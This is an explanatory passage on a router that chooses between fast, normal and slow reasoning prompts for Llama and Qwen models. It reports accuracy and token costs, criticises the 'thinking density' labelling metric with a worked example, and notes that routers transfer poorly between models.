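The router comes close to the slow mode's accuracy with a third of the tokens, but the normal prompt alone does almost as well. With Llama 3.1 8B, the router was 0.4 points more accurate than the normal prompt and used 19% fewer tokens. Its clearest success was on common-sense questions with Qwen, where it scored 79.4% with 52 tokens. The normal prompt scored 74.1% on these questions, and the slow prompt scored 80.8% with 369 tokens.

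The way the researchers chose the router's training labels may limit its performance. They ran each question ten times in each mode and labelled it with the mode that had the highest "thinking density", which is accuracy divided by the average number of tokens. Suppose the fast mode is right twice in ten runs with 7 tokens, and the normal mode is right every time with 134. Their densities are 0.2/7 = 0.029 and 1/134 = 0.007, so the label is "fast", although the fast mode is wrong 80% of the time. By this measure, always using the fast mode would also be far better than using the router. A developer who cares about correctness could instead choose the mode that reaches a required accuracy with the fewest tokens.

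A router also has to fit the model it is used with. When Li and colleagues paired Llama with the router trained for Qwen, average accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and when they paired Qwen with the router trained for Llama, it fell by 2.8 points. Questions that one model can answer at once may need written steps from another, so a team that replaces its model should test its router again, and probably retrain it.
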